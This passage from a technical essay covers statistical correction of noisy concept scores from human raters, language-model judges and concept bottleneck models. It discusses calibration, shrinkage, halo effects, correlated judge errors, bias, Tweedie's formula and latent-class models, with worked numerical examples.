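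The result assumes that predictions do not differ between places that did and did not receive aid if their true wealth is the same. This assumption may fail in practice. For example, if an aid project builds a road and the network associates roads with wealth, predictions will rise even where incomes do not.

Stretching also makes individual predictions less accurate. Based on the published R² and slope, the linear correction should increase the squared error of the wealth predictions by about a third. In the essay example, stretching the calibrated scores by 3/2 restores the raw scores and raises the expected squared error from 0.0133 back to 0.020. Training with a loss that penalises average errors within each fifth of the wealth distribution raised the slope to 0.99 but also lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

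Pettersson and colleagues also test a nonlinear correction based on Tweedie's formula, and its history shows how easily the two error models are confused. In the 2025 version, they derive it from the classical model, under which the formula would shrink the predictions further. In the version published in 2026, they reject that model for machine-learning predictions, adopt Berkson error and reverse the sign. The simulation results are the same in both versions, so the mistake was probably in the derivation, not the code.

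A school evaluating a writing course would face the same choice. If the course raised true organisation by 0.09, calibrated scores would show a gain of 0.06, and shrinking them again would reduce that gain to 0.04. Shrinkage also affects counts above a threshold. In the essay example, 16% of essays have a true value above 0.8, but only 11% have a calibrated score that high, and 3% do after a second shrinkage.

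Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found this effect when they used language models to estimate the share of AI answers that workers would accept. Even after they calibrated the models' scores to the average worker rating, the share above the acceptance threshold was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance instead reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. Calibrated scores are right for judging a single essay, but estimating how many essays pass requires a different calculation.

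### Scores that do need shrinking

Not every score is calibrated. After a classifier has memorised the labels, it can keep reducing its training loss by pushing probabilities toward 0 or 1, and that confidence may be unjustified on new essays. If a network exaggerates every calibrated distance from the mean by half, its scores have the same variance and slope as the raw scores in the table. Multiplying each distance by 2/3 is then exactly right, even though no measuring instrument was involved, because the correction depends on the slope rather than its cause.

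Researchers have rarely checked whether concept scores behave like measurements. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that researchers typically evaluate methods for estimating uncertainty on the final predictions. It also warns that joint training can let a concept score carry information about the final answer beyond the concept itself. Zhao and colleagues average rubric levels by their probabilities, which favours calibration, but their ranking loss can exaggerate differences. They don't report the slope of labels on scores, which would show whether the scores are calibrated.

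Similarity scores are even less likely to be calibrated. Nothing in the training of CLIP, the picture-and-text network, makes its score for "black wings" match the share of pictures with that score that show black wings. If the similarity is 0.20 for pictures without black wings and 0.30 for pictures with them, the scores need to be shifted and stretched by a factor of ten, with some allowance for noise. The Gaussian model has no term for a change of scale, so these scores need rescaling against labels first.

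The variation between runs of a language model resembles measurement error. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most common rating. The ratings were also inflated and bunched near the top of the scale.

Averaging several runs usually corrects this noise better than shrinking does. Suppose a model's ratings of an essay varied exactly as the true values of such essays do. In the one-concept example, a single rating would have a variance of 0.040, the same as that of the true values, and an expected squared error of 0.0267. Shrinking it by the best factor, again 2/3, would reduce the error to 0.0222. The average of many ratings would be calibrated, with an error of 0.0133.

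But real language models do not usually have calibrated averages. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 Portuguese and English essays at least three times each, though one model graded only the Portuguese essays. One or two ratings were enough for a highly reproducible score, but on most of the essay sets the scores were less accurate than a second trained human's. On the Portuguese essays, the most and least severe models differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although all 12 had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. If a model's scores are as spread out as the human scores, a correlation of 0.5 means a slope of 0.5 when predicting human scores from the model's, so the model's scores need substantial shrinking. They also need a shift whose size depends on the model.

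Lyu and Thompson found errors of the same kind outside education. They compared scores from 33 set-ups of language-model judges with 4,501 ratings from workers, who used a scale from 1 to 9 to judge AI answers to tasks from occupations they knew. The average score was too low in 29 set-ups and too high in the other 4. After calibration, the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in the ratings. Part of the unexplained variance is noise in the workers' ratings, since each answer had only one rating.

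A small spread is not enough to make a score calibrated. The scores of GPT-OSS-120B, one of these judges, were only 0.12 points too high on average, and their standard deviation was 83% of the workers'. But if the scores explain at most 8.5% of the variance in the ratings, their correlation with the ratings is at most about 0.29, and the slope of ratings on scores is at most 0.29 / 0.83 = 0.35. The scores should therefore be moved about two-thirds of the way to the mean, even though they already vary less than the ratings.

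Calibration can also differ between criteria for the same model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Its probabilities were calibrated on two sets of yes-or-no criteria, for chemistry answers and health advice. On traits of essays by English learners, such as grammar and vocabulary, its confidence was almost useless for predicting whether it was right. It chose the wrong level 86% of the time when its confidence was fairly low and 87% when it was highest. Its vocabulary levels were also 1.28 too low on average, and shrinking toward the average score would not correct that error.

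Fixing these problems need not take many labels. Sunkavalli reports that calibrating on 30 to 100 essays marked by people removes most of the error that calibration can remove. The worst model marked so severely that 56% of its fail decisions at a pass mark, or a similarly defined share, were wrong, and calibration cut this to 10%.

### What calibrated scores can still gain from each other

Joint correction can still be useful when each concept is calibrated separately. In the two-concept example, the separately corrected scores were each calibrated, but joint correction reduced the expected squared error for evidence from 0.020 to 0.013.

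With several concepts, the test regresses each concept's trusted labels on all the scores. If no further correction would help, a concept's own score has a weight of 1 and the others have weights of 0. In this example, the weights for evidence are 0.66 on its own calibrated score and 0.54 on the organisation score. For the essay whose separately corrected scores are 0.84 and 0.50, these weights give the same evidence score as before, 0.66.

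The classical formula can't produce these weights, because it estimates the prior variance by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores, which is wrong for calibrated scores. The calibrated evidence scores have a variance of 0.020, which happens to equal their expected squared error. Using that error as the noise variance therefore gives a prior variance of zero, and the formula puts a weight of −0.34 on the evidence score. The same essay would then get a corrected evidence score of 0.76, and a lower original score would have made the corrected one even higher.

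Estimating the prior from jointly corrected scores is also misleading. Because the joint correction uses each score to adjust the other, the corrected scores in this example have a correlation of 0.93, although the true values have a correlation of only 0.8. A second joint correction based on the 0.93 figure would treat the two concepts as more alike than they are.

The possible gain disappears if each concept's score is already the best guess from the whole text, because the other scores are computed from the same text and add no information. Real scorers may not make the best guess. In REC-CBM, for instance, the separate summary for evidence may leave out passages that show good organisation and would have helped predict the use of evidence.

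## Errors that are shared across concepts, biased or uneven

Even a score that behaves like a measurement can have errors that don't fit the Gaussian model. The model assumes that errors in different concepts are independent, average zero, and are equally large on average for every essay. The errors of human and automated graders often violate all three assumptions.

### One impression, several scores

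A teacher annoyed by bad spelling may also mark an essay down for organisation and evidence. This is an example of the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, where one impression affects the ratings of several qualities. The errors in those ratings become correlated, so a teacher who underrates an essay's organisation will probably underrate its evidence too.

Automated scorers have other sources of shared error. All of REC-CBM's concepts rely on the same text encoder, so a poor representation of one passage can distort several scores at once.

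The training labels may contain a halo effect too. Zhao and colleagues told the language models that drafted their labels to score each concept independently, but asked for all the scores in one reply. If an overall impression influenced those labels, the scorer could learn that impression from the text. Six of the Mohler concepts have label correlations of 0.52–0.89, and we can't tell from the labels alone how much of that correlation is real.

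### Subtracting the other score

Suppose that organisation and evidence are unrelated, each with a prior variance of 0.04. Each score has a noise variance of 0.02, but the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 0.016. The diagonal matrix D has no place for this number. Replacing D with a full noise covariance matrix Γ gives

A = Σ(Σ + Γ)⁻¹.

- Σ has rows (0.040, 0) and (0, 0.040).
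- Γ has rows (0.020, 0.016) and (0.016, 0.020).
- A has rows (0.718, −0.191) and (−0.191, 0.718).

The correction for organisation subtracts part of the evidence score. A high evidence score suggests that the grader was generous to this essay, in which case the organisation score is probably too high as well. Because the concepts are unrelated, a high evidence score provides no information about the essay's true organisation.

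A model builder who assumes independent errors will attribute the covariance of 0.016 to the concepts themselves. The correction then adds part of the evidence score instead of subtracting it.

| Correction for organisation | Weight on organisation | Weight on evidence | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Joint, assuming independent errors | 0.641 | 0.096 | 0.0159 |
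| Each concept alone | 0.667 | 0 | 0.0133 |
| Joint, with the full noise covariance | 0.718 | −0.191 | 0.0113 |

The mistaken joint correction still beats no correction, but it is worse than correcting each concept alone. Its own formula gives an expected squared error of 0.0128, so it wrongly appears to be the better of the two. For an essay that scores 0.9 on both concepts, the mistaken correction gives 0.82 for each, while the right correction gives 0.76.

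The difference arises partly because shared errors mostly cancel in the gap between the two scores but remain in their average. The gap therefore has a reliability of 0.91, while the average has only 0.53. The mistaken correction keeps 55% of the gap and 74% of the average, so it removes much of the reliable information about strengths and weaknesses and keeps too much of the grader's overall impression.

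Real concepts are usually related, which pushes the weight on the other score back up. If both concepts have the same prior variance and the same noise variance, this weight is positive when the true values are more strongly correlated than the errors, negative when they are less strongly correlated, and zero when the two correlations are equal, in which case correcting each concept alone is best. Weakly shared errors do little harm. In the example, reducing the error correlation from 0.8 to 0.3 would give the mistaken correction an expected squared error of 0.0137, barely above the 0.0133 for separate correction.

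The mistake can't be detected from the scores alone, because both explanations predict the same covariance. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about language models used as judges to grade answers. With one judge and one prompt, the judge's errors merge with the variation among the answers and among the rubric items, and no statistic computed from those components can separate them.

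### Halo effects in people and language models

In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) asked 200 trainee teachers to rate nine qualities of stories by sixth-grade learners of English. Each trainee rated four randomly assigned stories, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. Spelling and vocabulary were the main causes of halo effects. Ratings of grammatical correctness, grammatical complexity and communicative effect depended mainly on qualities other than the one being rated. Experienced teachers might rate more accurately.

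Sunkavalli compared language models with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. He fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality and each rater's severity, then measured how strongly the remaining errors in a rater's sub-scores correlated with each other. A high correlation suggests a halo effect.

| | Language models, median | Language models, range | Two human raters |
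|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The language models seem to have had no more halo than the people, and usually less. But an earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for the models and the people, suggested the opposite. The human correlations on these two sets also ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to human ratings alone. These correlations therefore can't be treated as the noise correlation in the Gaussian model, and Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unresolved.

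Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, found a more surprising sign of a halo. They used 140 essays, mostly by Asian learners of English, with reference scores based on 12 consistent raters. GPT-4.1's scores for the complexity of the language had a rank correlation of 0.848 with the reference scores for complexity, but its overall scores correlated with them more strongly, at 0.927. For willingness to communicate, the correlation was 0.340 using GPT-4.1's scores for that quality and 0.910 using its overall scores.

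The reference scores may have caused much of this. The human raters gave an overall score before rating the separate qualities, and the reference scores for complexity and overall quality correlated at 0.993. If the raters' overall impressions shaped their complexity ratings, a model could match them best by basing its complexity scores on overall quality too. A correction fitted to such ratings would also learn to preserve the halo.

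Language models can still distinguish some qualities. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, GPT-4.1 was slightly better than a single human rater at identifying a learner's relative weaknesses and slightly worse at identifying relative strengths. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested two language-model judges on four qualities of summaries. The judges separated the qualities about as sharply as experts did, and far more sharply than crowd workers. But the judges grouped the qualities differently from the experts, so sharp separation doesn't guarantee that each score measures the right quality.

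### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using several language models may not solve the problem, because their errors are also correlated, even if their overall impressions differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

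A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Differences in question difficulty make errors coincide, but Kohli estimates that they explain only 7–14% of the shortfall.

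Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but the errors of newer models don't seem to be any more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that chose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The average was 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91–93% of the time. Together, those three judges provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

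Wrong reference answers could explain part of the higher figure. If 4% of these answers were wrong and the judges' other errors were independent, three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still have an error correlation of about 0.48. But a few wrong reference answers can't explain the high correlation (0.60) on a second collection, where the same three models were right only 71% of the time.

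Judges of a different design may share these errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors that Jev, the model that returns probabilities, made on each of seven sets of graded criteria. Three language models then judged the same cases one criterion at a time, and 96.0% of their verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, 50.3% would have matched. The share was similar when the models read the whole rubric at once. The human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible answers.

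These figures concern choices between fixed answers, but the same arithmetic applies to numerical scores. If nine judges each have a noise variance of 0.020 and an error correlation of 0.39, the noise variance of their average is 0.009, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent. Estimating each judge's noise variance from the judges' disagreements would give about 0.012 instead of 0.020, because shared errors cause no disagreement.

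### Measuring or preventing shared errors

A model builder who knows the full noise covariance Γ can use it in the formula for A. Estimating it requires a second grader whose errors are independent of the model's. If a teacher marks a sample of the essays, the covariance between the model's organisation scores and the teacher's evidence marks estimates the true covariance of the two concepts. Subtracting this from the covariance between the model's own two scores leaves the part due to shared errors. In the example, the estimated true covariance would be 0 and the part due to shared errors would be 0.016.

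Regressing the teacher's marks on all the model's scores is simpler and, with enough essays, gives the same correction, including the negative weight. Both methods fail if the same irrelevant feature affects the teacher's marks and the model's scores. For example, if the teacher and the model both lower the evidence score for bad spelling, some of the shared error will look like a real relationship between concepts.

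In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) model shared errors without a second human score. Their Gaussian version assumes the scores of several judges depend on true quality and on a few hidden "confounders", such as a preference for long answers. It estimates these factors from the judges' scores and, by default, treats the strongest one as quality. The method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. But if a shared bias is stronger than the shared perception of quality, the method will by default treat the bias as quality. For such cases, they suggest using a small set of human-rated examples.

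Using a different rater for each concept removes the correlation between errors that comes from sharing a rater, which makes the scores more useful when the concepts are related. Suppose organisation and evidence have a true correlation of 0.8, with the same variances as before. If one rater scores both and the errors also have a correlation of 0.8, the best possible correction has an expected squared error of 0.0133. With separate raters and independent errors, it is 0.0107. But each rater still sees the whole essay, so the same spelling mistakes can influence all of them. Correcting the spelling before they read the essay would remove that influence.

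The equivalent for a language model is a separate prompt for each concept. Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper models on 125 Portuguese essays. The median correlation of the remaining errors fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Separate prompts are worth using but probably don't remove the halo completely. When Bannò and colleagues used a separate prompt for each quality, the overall score still tracked some qualities better.

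### Constant bias

If a model scores every essay 0.1 too low, shrinkage doesn't correct the bias. Write the score as s = z + b + ε, where b is the constant bias. If the prior mean μ is correct, the corrected score is off by ρb on average, so two-thirds of the bias remains when the reliability ρ is 2/3. But model builders usually estimate μ from the scores, which puts the bias into the prior mean too, and the corrected scores are then too low by the full 0.1 on average. The expected squared error is 0.0133 + 0.1² = 0.0233, almost half of which comes from the bias.

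With trusted labels, the bias is easy to estimate as the average difference between score and label. With 30 essays, a noise variance of 0.02 in both the scores and the labels, and independent errors, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.037. Subtracting the estimated bias would reduce its contribution to the expected squared error from 0.01 to about 0.0013.

Real language models can have much larger biases than trained people. On four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the score range, while the most and least severe of 11 models differed by 15–33%. Part of this contrast arises because there were more models than raters, but after adjusting for that, the models' severity still varied 8–15 times as much as the raters'.

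He also tested how many human-scored essays it takes to correct the bias. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the models' typical error averaged 191 points before correction. Subtracting a constant estimated from 10 essays reduced the error to 167, and estimating the constant from 100 reduced it only to 160, so most of the remaining error wasn't a constant bias.

A bias can also depend on an essay's quality. On two of the English sets, every model scored strong essays too low relative to weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth generally showed the reverse. A linear correction with both a slope and a constant can handle the simpler cases.

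The bias can also change between versions of a scoring model. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Anyone who updates the scoring model therefore needs to estimate the bias again.

### Uneven noise

The matrix D gives each concept one noise variance for every essay, but some essays are harder to score than others. Suppose that half the essays are clear, with a noise variance of 0.005 for organisation, and half are unclear, with 0.035. The average is still 0.02 and the prior variance 0.04, so a single shrinkage factor would be 2/3. With a separate factor for each kind of essay, the formula gives

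- clear essays: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.005) = 0.89
- unclear essays: 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.035) = 0.53.

A score of 0.9 then becomes 0.87 for a clear essay and 0.76 for an unclear one, instead of 0.80 for both.

| Expected squared error | Clear essays | Unclear essays | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0050 | 0.0350 | 0.0200 |
| Single factor | 0.0067 | 0.0200 | 0.0133 |
| Separate factors | 0.0044 | 0.0187 | 0.0116 |

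On average, separate factors are only modestly more accurate than the single factor. But on the clear essays, using the single factor is less accurate than making no correction.

A model builder can estimate input-specific noise by comparing scores with trusted labels in groups that probably differ in difficulty, such as essays shorter and longer than 512 tokens. This needs a fair number of labels, because for Gaussian errors the standard error of a variance estimated from n essays is about √(2/n) of the variance itself, or 20% for 50 essays. The builder can also train a second network to predict the squared difference between score and label from the text. If the labels are noisy, the builder has to subtract their noise variance from the result.

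Other methods need no labels. For example, REC-CBM's probabilities for the rubric levels are more spread out when the model is uncertain. But this spread is not a noise variance, because a calibrated score needs no shrinkage even when the model is uncertain. Differences between repeated runs or between several models may also help, but they miss errors that the runs or models share.

A model can also be confidently wrong, as Jev was on the essays by English learners. On the other six sets of graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev was more confident in a correct verdict than in a wrong one 57–70% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

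Poor estimates of which essays are noisy can be worse than none. In the example, assigning the two factors at random gives an expected squared error of 0.0153, compared with 0.0133 for the single factor. The model builder has to classify about 77% of the essays correctly to match the single factor's error. With less reliable estimates, keeping both factors closer to 2/3 is safer.

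## Concepts whose values are not Gaussian

The correction also assumes that true concept values follow a Gaussian distribution, but many concepts have only a few possible values. A bird either has a red crown or doesn't, and a rubric may allow only three levels. The formula is still the best linear rule for such concepts, but it no longer gives the posterior mean, and a nonlinear rule can do much better for rare concepts.

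### A rare yes-or-no concept

Suppose 10% of birds have a red crown. Code these birds as z = 1 and the others as z = 0. The mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the noise variance is also 0.09, the reliability is 1/2 and the linear rule is

0.1 + 0.5(s − 0.1).

With only two possible values, the posterior mean is simply the probability that the bird has a red crown. By Bayes' rule, the odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the two Gaussian likelihoods:

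(0.1 / 0.9) × exp((s − 0.5) / 0.09).

For a score of 1, the odds of a red crown are about 29 to 1, so the exact posterior is 0.97, while the linear rule gives 0.55. A score of 0.5 is equally likely with and without a red crown, so the exact posterior stays at the prior of 0.10, but the linear rule raises it to 0.30.

The expected squared error is 0.090 for the raw scores, 0.045 for the linear rule and 0.019 for the exact posterior. The linear rule also gets the uncertainty wrong. *How many samples are needed to reliably approximate the best linear estimator* (2021) points out that the remaining error is independent of the score only in special cases such as the Gaussian model. Here the posterior variance is 0.0004 for a score of 0 and 0.25 for a score of 0.7, but the Gaussian formula gives 0.045 for both.

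The table keeps the noise variance at 0.09 and varies how common the concept is.

| Birds with the concept | Reliability | Score of 1, linear rule | Score of 1, exact posterior | Expected squared error, linear | Expected squared error, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

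The linear rule works worst for rare concepts, because it uses only a concept's mean and variance, and a rare concept's variance is small. If 1% of birds have a concept, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so those birds' true value of 1 lies about ten standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian prior makes such a value practically impossible, so the rule treats a score of 1 as almost pure noise.

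This matters when someone reads corrected scores above 0.5 as "present". At 10%, the linear rule would miss 37% of the red crowns, and the exact posterior would miss 16%. At 1%, no score between 0 and 1 would count as present under the linear rule.

Concepts are often this rare. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses four image collections in which the average share of positive concept labels ranges from 12% to 22%.

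### Values outside the allowed range

A linear correction can also produce values outside a concept's possible range. With one concept, the corrected value lies between the score and the mean, so it falls outside the range only if the score does. Gaussian noise often pushes scores below 0, and in the red-crown example a third of the corrected values are negative.

Joint correction can produce a value outside the range 0 to 1 even when every score is inside it. Suppose wings are red on 10% of birds, black on 50% and brown on 40%, and each colour's score has a noise variance of 0.09. The joint correction for red gives the red score a weight of 0.40 and the black and brown scores weights of −0.20 each. A bird that scores 0 for red, 0.8 for black and 0.6 for brown then gets a corrected red value of −0.04, which can be clipped to 0, though clipping doesn't fix the correction rule itself.

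When a yes-or-no concept is scored between 0 and 1, the error depends on the true value, which violates an assumption of the measurement model. If the true value is 0, the error can't be negative, and if it is 1, the error can't be positive. The red-crown calculation suits scores that can go beyond the two true values, such as rescaled similarities. If the score is a probability, it is better to check its calibration first.

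A Gaussian prior can also move a score in the wrong direction when the true values are limited to a few rubric levels. Suppose the true values are 0, 0.5 and 1 for 10%, 30% and 60% of essays, with a noise variance of 0.0225. The mean is 0.75, so the linear rule raises a score of 0.60 to about 0.63. The exact posterior mean is lower, at 0.53, because the nearest possible value is 0.5. But even if the label has only three levels, the latent value can fall anywhere between them if it is the average mark from a large pool of readers. The Gaussian assumption is then more reasonable.

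### Tweedie's formula

The exact posterior for red crowns required knowing that z is 0 or 1. Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean under any prior without requiring us to specify it. *Tweedie Calculus* (Torres, 2026) traces the formula to a 1926 paper by Dyson, who attributed it to the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Herbert Robbins later credited the statistician Maurice Tweedie, after whom it is now named.

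Let p(s) be the density of the observed scores, roughly the height of their histogram. It is the Gaussian noise density averaged over the prior:

p(s) = E[φ(s − z)],

where φ is the density of the noise and the average is over z. The slope of φ(s − z) with respect to s is φ(s − z) × (z − s) / σ². The slope of p(s) is therefore

p′(s) = E[φ(s − z)(z − s)] / σ².

Weighting each z by φ(s − z) and dividing by p(s) is what Bayes' rule does, so the average on the right equals p(s) × (E[z | s] − s). Rearranging gives

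**E[z | s] = s + σ² × d/ds log p(s).**

The formula moves each score toward nearby values that are more common. If the scores are Gaussian with variance V, the slope of log p(s) is −(s − μ)/V, and the formula becomes the linear correction μ + ρ(s − μ). If the histogram has peaks at 0 and 1, the formula moves scores near each peak toward that peak, which a linear correction can't do.

The formula still requires Gaussian noise with a known variance. For a yes-or-no concept, we can estimate that variance from the scores alone, which isn't possible under a Gaussian prior. Each hump in the distribution of scores comes from a single true value, so its width is due only to noise. In practice, the humps have to be distinct, and their shape would be distorted if the amount of noise varied between birds.

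### Only a Gaussian prior makes the rule linear

Tweedie's formula also settles when the linear correction is exact. If the noise is Gaussian and independent of the latent value, the posterior mean is a linear function of the score if and only if the prior is Gaussian. Barnes, Dytso and colleagues (2023), in *L1 Estimation*, give four proofs of this known theorem, and the shortest takes three steps:

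1. If the posterior mean is linear, Tweedie's formula makes the slope of log p(s) linear too.
2. The logarithm of the density is then quadratic, so the scores are Gaussian.
3. The scores are the latent values plus independent Gaussian noise, and that sum can be Gaussian only if the latent values are.

*Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (2024) states the same result for several scores at once.

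A prior can be far from Gaussian and still have a posterior mean that is close to a straight line, so the linear rule isn't necessarily bad when the prior isn't Gaussian. Barnes and Dytso (2025), in *Functional uniqueness and stability of Gaussian priors in optimal L1 estimation*, prove that a nearly linear posterior mean requires a nearly Gaussian prior, but their bound is loose. When the prior and noise variances are both 1, even a mean squared difference of one millionth between the posterior mean and a straight line gives a bound above 1 on the distance between the prior and a Gaussian. That distance can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the prior in this case.

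The theorem also depends on the noise, and other kinds of noise have their own matching priors. Suppose a language model answers "Is this essay well organised?" ten times, and the chance of a yes varies across essays with a beta distribution (a common choice for probabilities) with parameters 1 and 3. After eight yeses, the posterior mean is (1 + 8) / (4 + 10) = 0.64. The linear rule gives exactly the same value with a mean of 0.25 and a reliability of 10/14, although neither the prior nor the noise is Gaussian.

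### The price of estimating a density

A model builder has to estimate p(s) and its slope from a finite number of scores. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that an error in the slope passes into the corrected score multiplied by σ². The extra expected squared error is therefore

σ⁴ × the average squared error of the slope.

In the red-crown example, the slope of log p(s) has a typical size of about 3.0. If the typical error in estimating it reaches 1.8, Tweedie's formula is no better than the linear rule.

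The slope is hardest to estimate for the birds that have the rare concept. With 1,000 birds and a histogram with bins 0.1 wide, the bins on either side of a score of 1 would hold about 14 and 13 birds. Estimating the slope from those two counts gives the corrected score a standard error of about 0.34. Near a score of 0, where the bins hold about 119 birds each, the standard error is about 0.12. Wider bins or a smooth curve would reduce the random error but flatten the humps.

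A common method fits a polynomial to log p(s). Datta and Polson (2025) prove in *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* that a quadratic corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but a polynomial of degree three or more doesn't correspond to any prior. Higher-degree fits can still give useful estimates, but these are not posterior means. If the curve fits badly, a higher score can get a lower corrected value, which never happens with a true posterior mean for one concept.

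Nonparametric maximum likelihood avoids this by estimating the prior itself. It finds the possible true values and weights that make the observed scores most likely, then computes the posterior mean by Bayes' rule. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) reports that for priors with light tails, the extra error from estimating the prior is almost inversely proportional to the number of scores. Concept values confined to a fixed range meet that condition. *Multivariate, Heteroscedastic Empirical Bayes via Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2021) extends the method to several scores with unequal noise.

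Estimating a joint histogram of several concepts still takes far more data than estimating a histogram of one. With ten bins per concept, a histogram of eight concepts has 100 million cells, while their covariance matrix has only 36 distinct entries.

### Gaussian models of logits

Another approach keeps the Gaussian distribution but applies it to logits, which have no upper or lower limit. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.1 has a logit of about −2.2. Any logit converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

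Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models, introduced in 2024, give the logits of all the concepts a joint Gaussian distribution for each image. Each logit determines the probability that its concept is present. The covariances let related concepts, such as a black crown and a black throat, occur together. The method models which concepts an image shows rather than errors in finished scores, so using it means training a new scorer.

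With a Gaussian on the logits, simple formulas no longer work. If a logit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability of the concept is 0.78, compared with 0.88 for a logit of exactly 2. The correct probability is an average over the whole Gaussian. With many related concepts, this average has no closed form, so the model estimates it from random samples. Seokhun Park (2026) points out in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that the resulting estimate of the likelihood is biased. A separate covariance matrix for each image also requires 6,328 numbers for the 112 bird attributes in CUB, and 398,278 for a set of 892 concepts.

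### A mixture of concept profiles

Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models drop the Gaussian. They assume that each image belongs to one of K hidden classes, each with a typical profile of concepts. The concepts are independent within a class but become dependent when the class is uncertain.

For example, suppose a photograph is equally likely to show an all-black bird or a brown one. In the first class, the wings are black with probability 0.95 and the body with probability 0.90. In the second, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10. The probability that both are black is

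(0.5 × 0.95 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.43.

Each is black with probability 0.5 on its own, so treating them as independent would give a probability of only 0.25 that both are black. The red-crown calculation is the simplest case of such a mixture, with one concept and two profiles.

In the full model, a network estimates the class probabilities from the image and adjusts each concept's probability within each class. The likelihood of a list of concept labels is a sum of K products and can be computed exactly. Missing labels drop out of the products.

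Seokhun Park tested the model on CUB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets each contain 60,000 small photographs, in 10 categories for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The table compares Park's model with a standard concept bottleneck model and with the Gaussian-logit model that predicts a covariance matrix for each image. Calibration error, in percentage points, is the average gap between the predicted probability of a concept and how often the concept is present.

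| | Standard model | Gaussian logits | Concept profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB: concept accuracy | 95.2% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| CUB: final accuracy | 67.5% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| CUB: concept calibration error | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10: concept accuracy | 85.4% | 85.9% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10: final accuracy | 69.6% | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| CIFAR-10: concept calibration error | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100: concept accuracy | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
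| CIFAR-100: final accuracy | 39.3% | 38.2% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100: concept calibration error | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The profiles score best in every row, but CUB is an unusually favourable test. All birds of a species have the same concept labels in CUB, so there are at most 200 different lists of labels. The model could use up to 200 classes, so it could come close to storing every list. This probably explains its large advantage in predicting complete lists on CUB, where its average negative log-likelihood was 1.2, compared with 9.2 for Gaussian logits. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, at 33.2 against 37.3. The CIFAR concept labels come from CLIP, so accuracy there measures agreement with CLIP.

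Modelling the links between concepts does little to improve accuracy on individual concepts. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of classes from one, which removes the links, to 200 raised concept accuracy only from 86.2% to 86.5%. The one-class version was already 0.8 points better than a comparable standard model, so most of the gain in concept accuracy came from something other than the links. Final accuracy rose more, from 69.2% to 71.2%. The small effect on concept accuracy makes sense if the network has already extracted most of the information in the image about each concept.

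The model also needs plenty of labels to learn its profiles. On CUB, it beat Gaussian logits in final accuracy with half of the concept labels missing (70.8% to 69.1%) but lost with 70% missing (65.6% to 67.3%). It takes much less compute to run, with 243,000 parameters for 900 concepts compared with 104 million, though the model had ten classes in that comparison and more in its best results.

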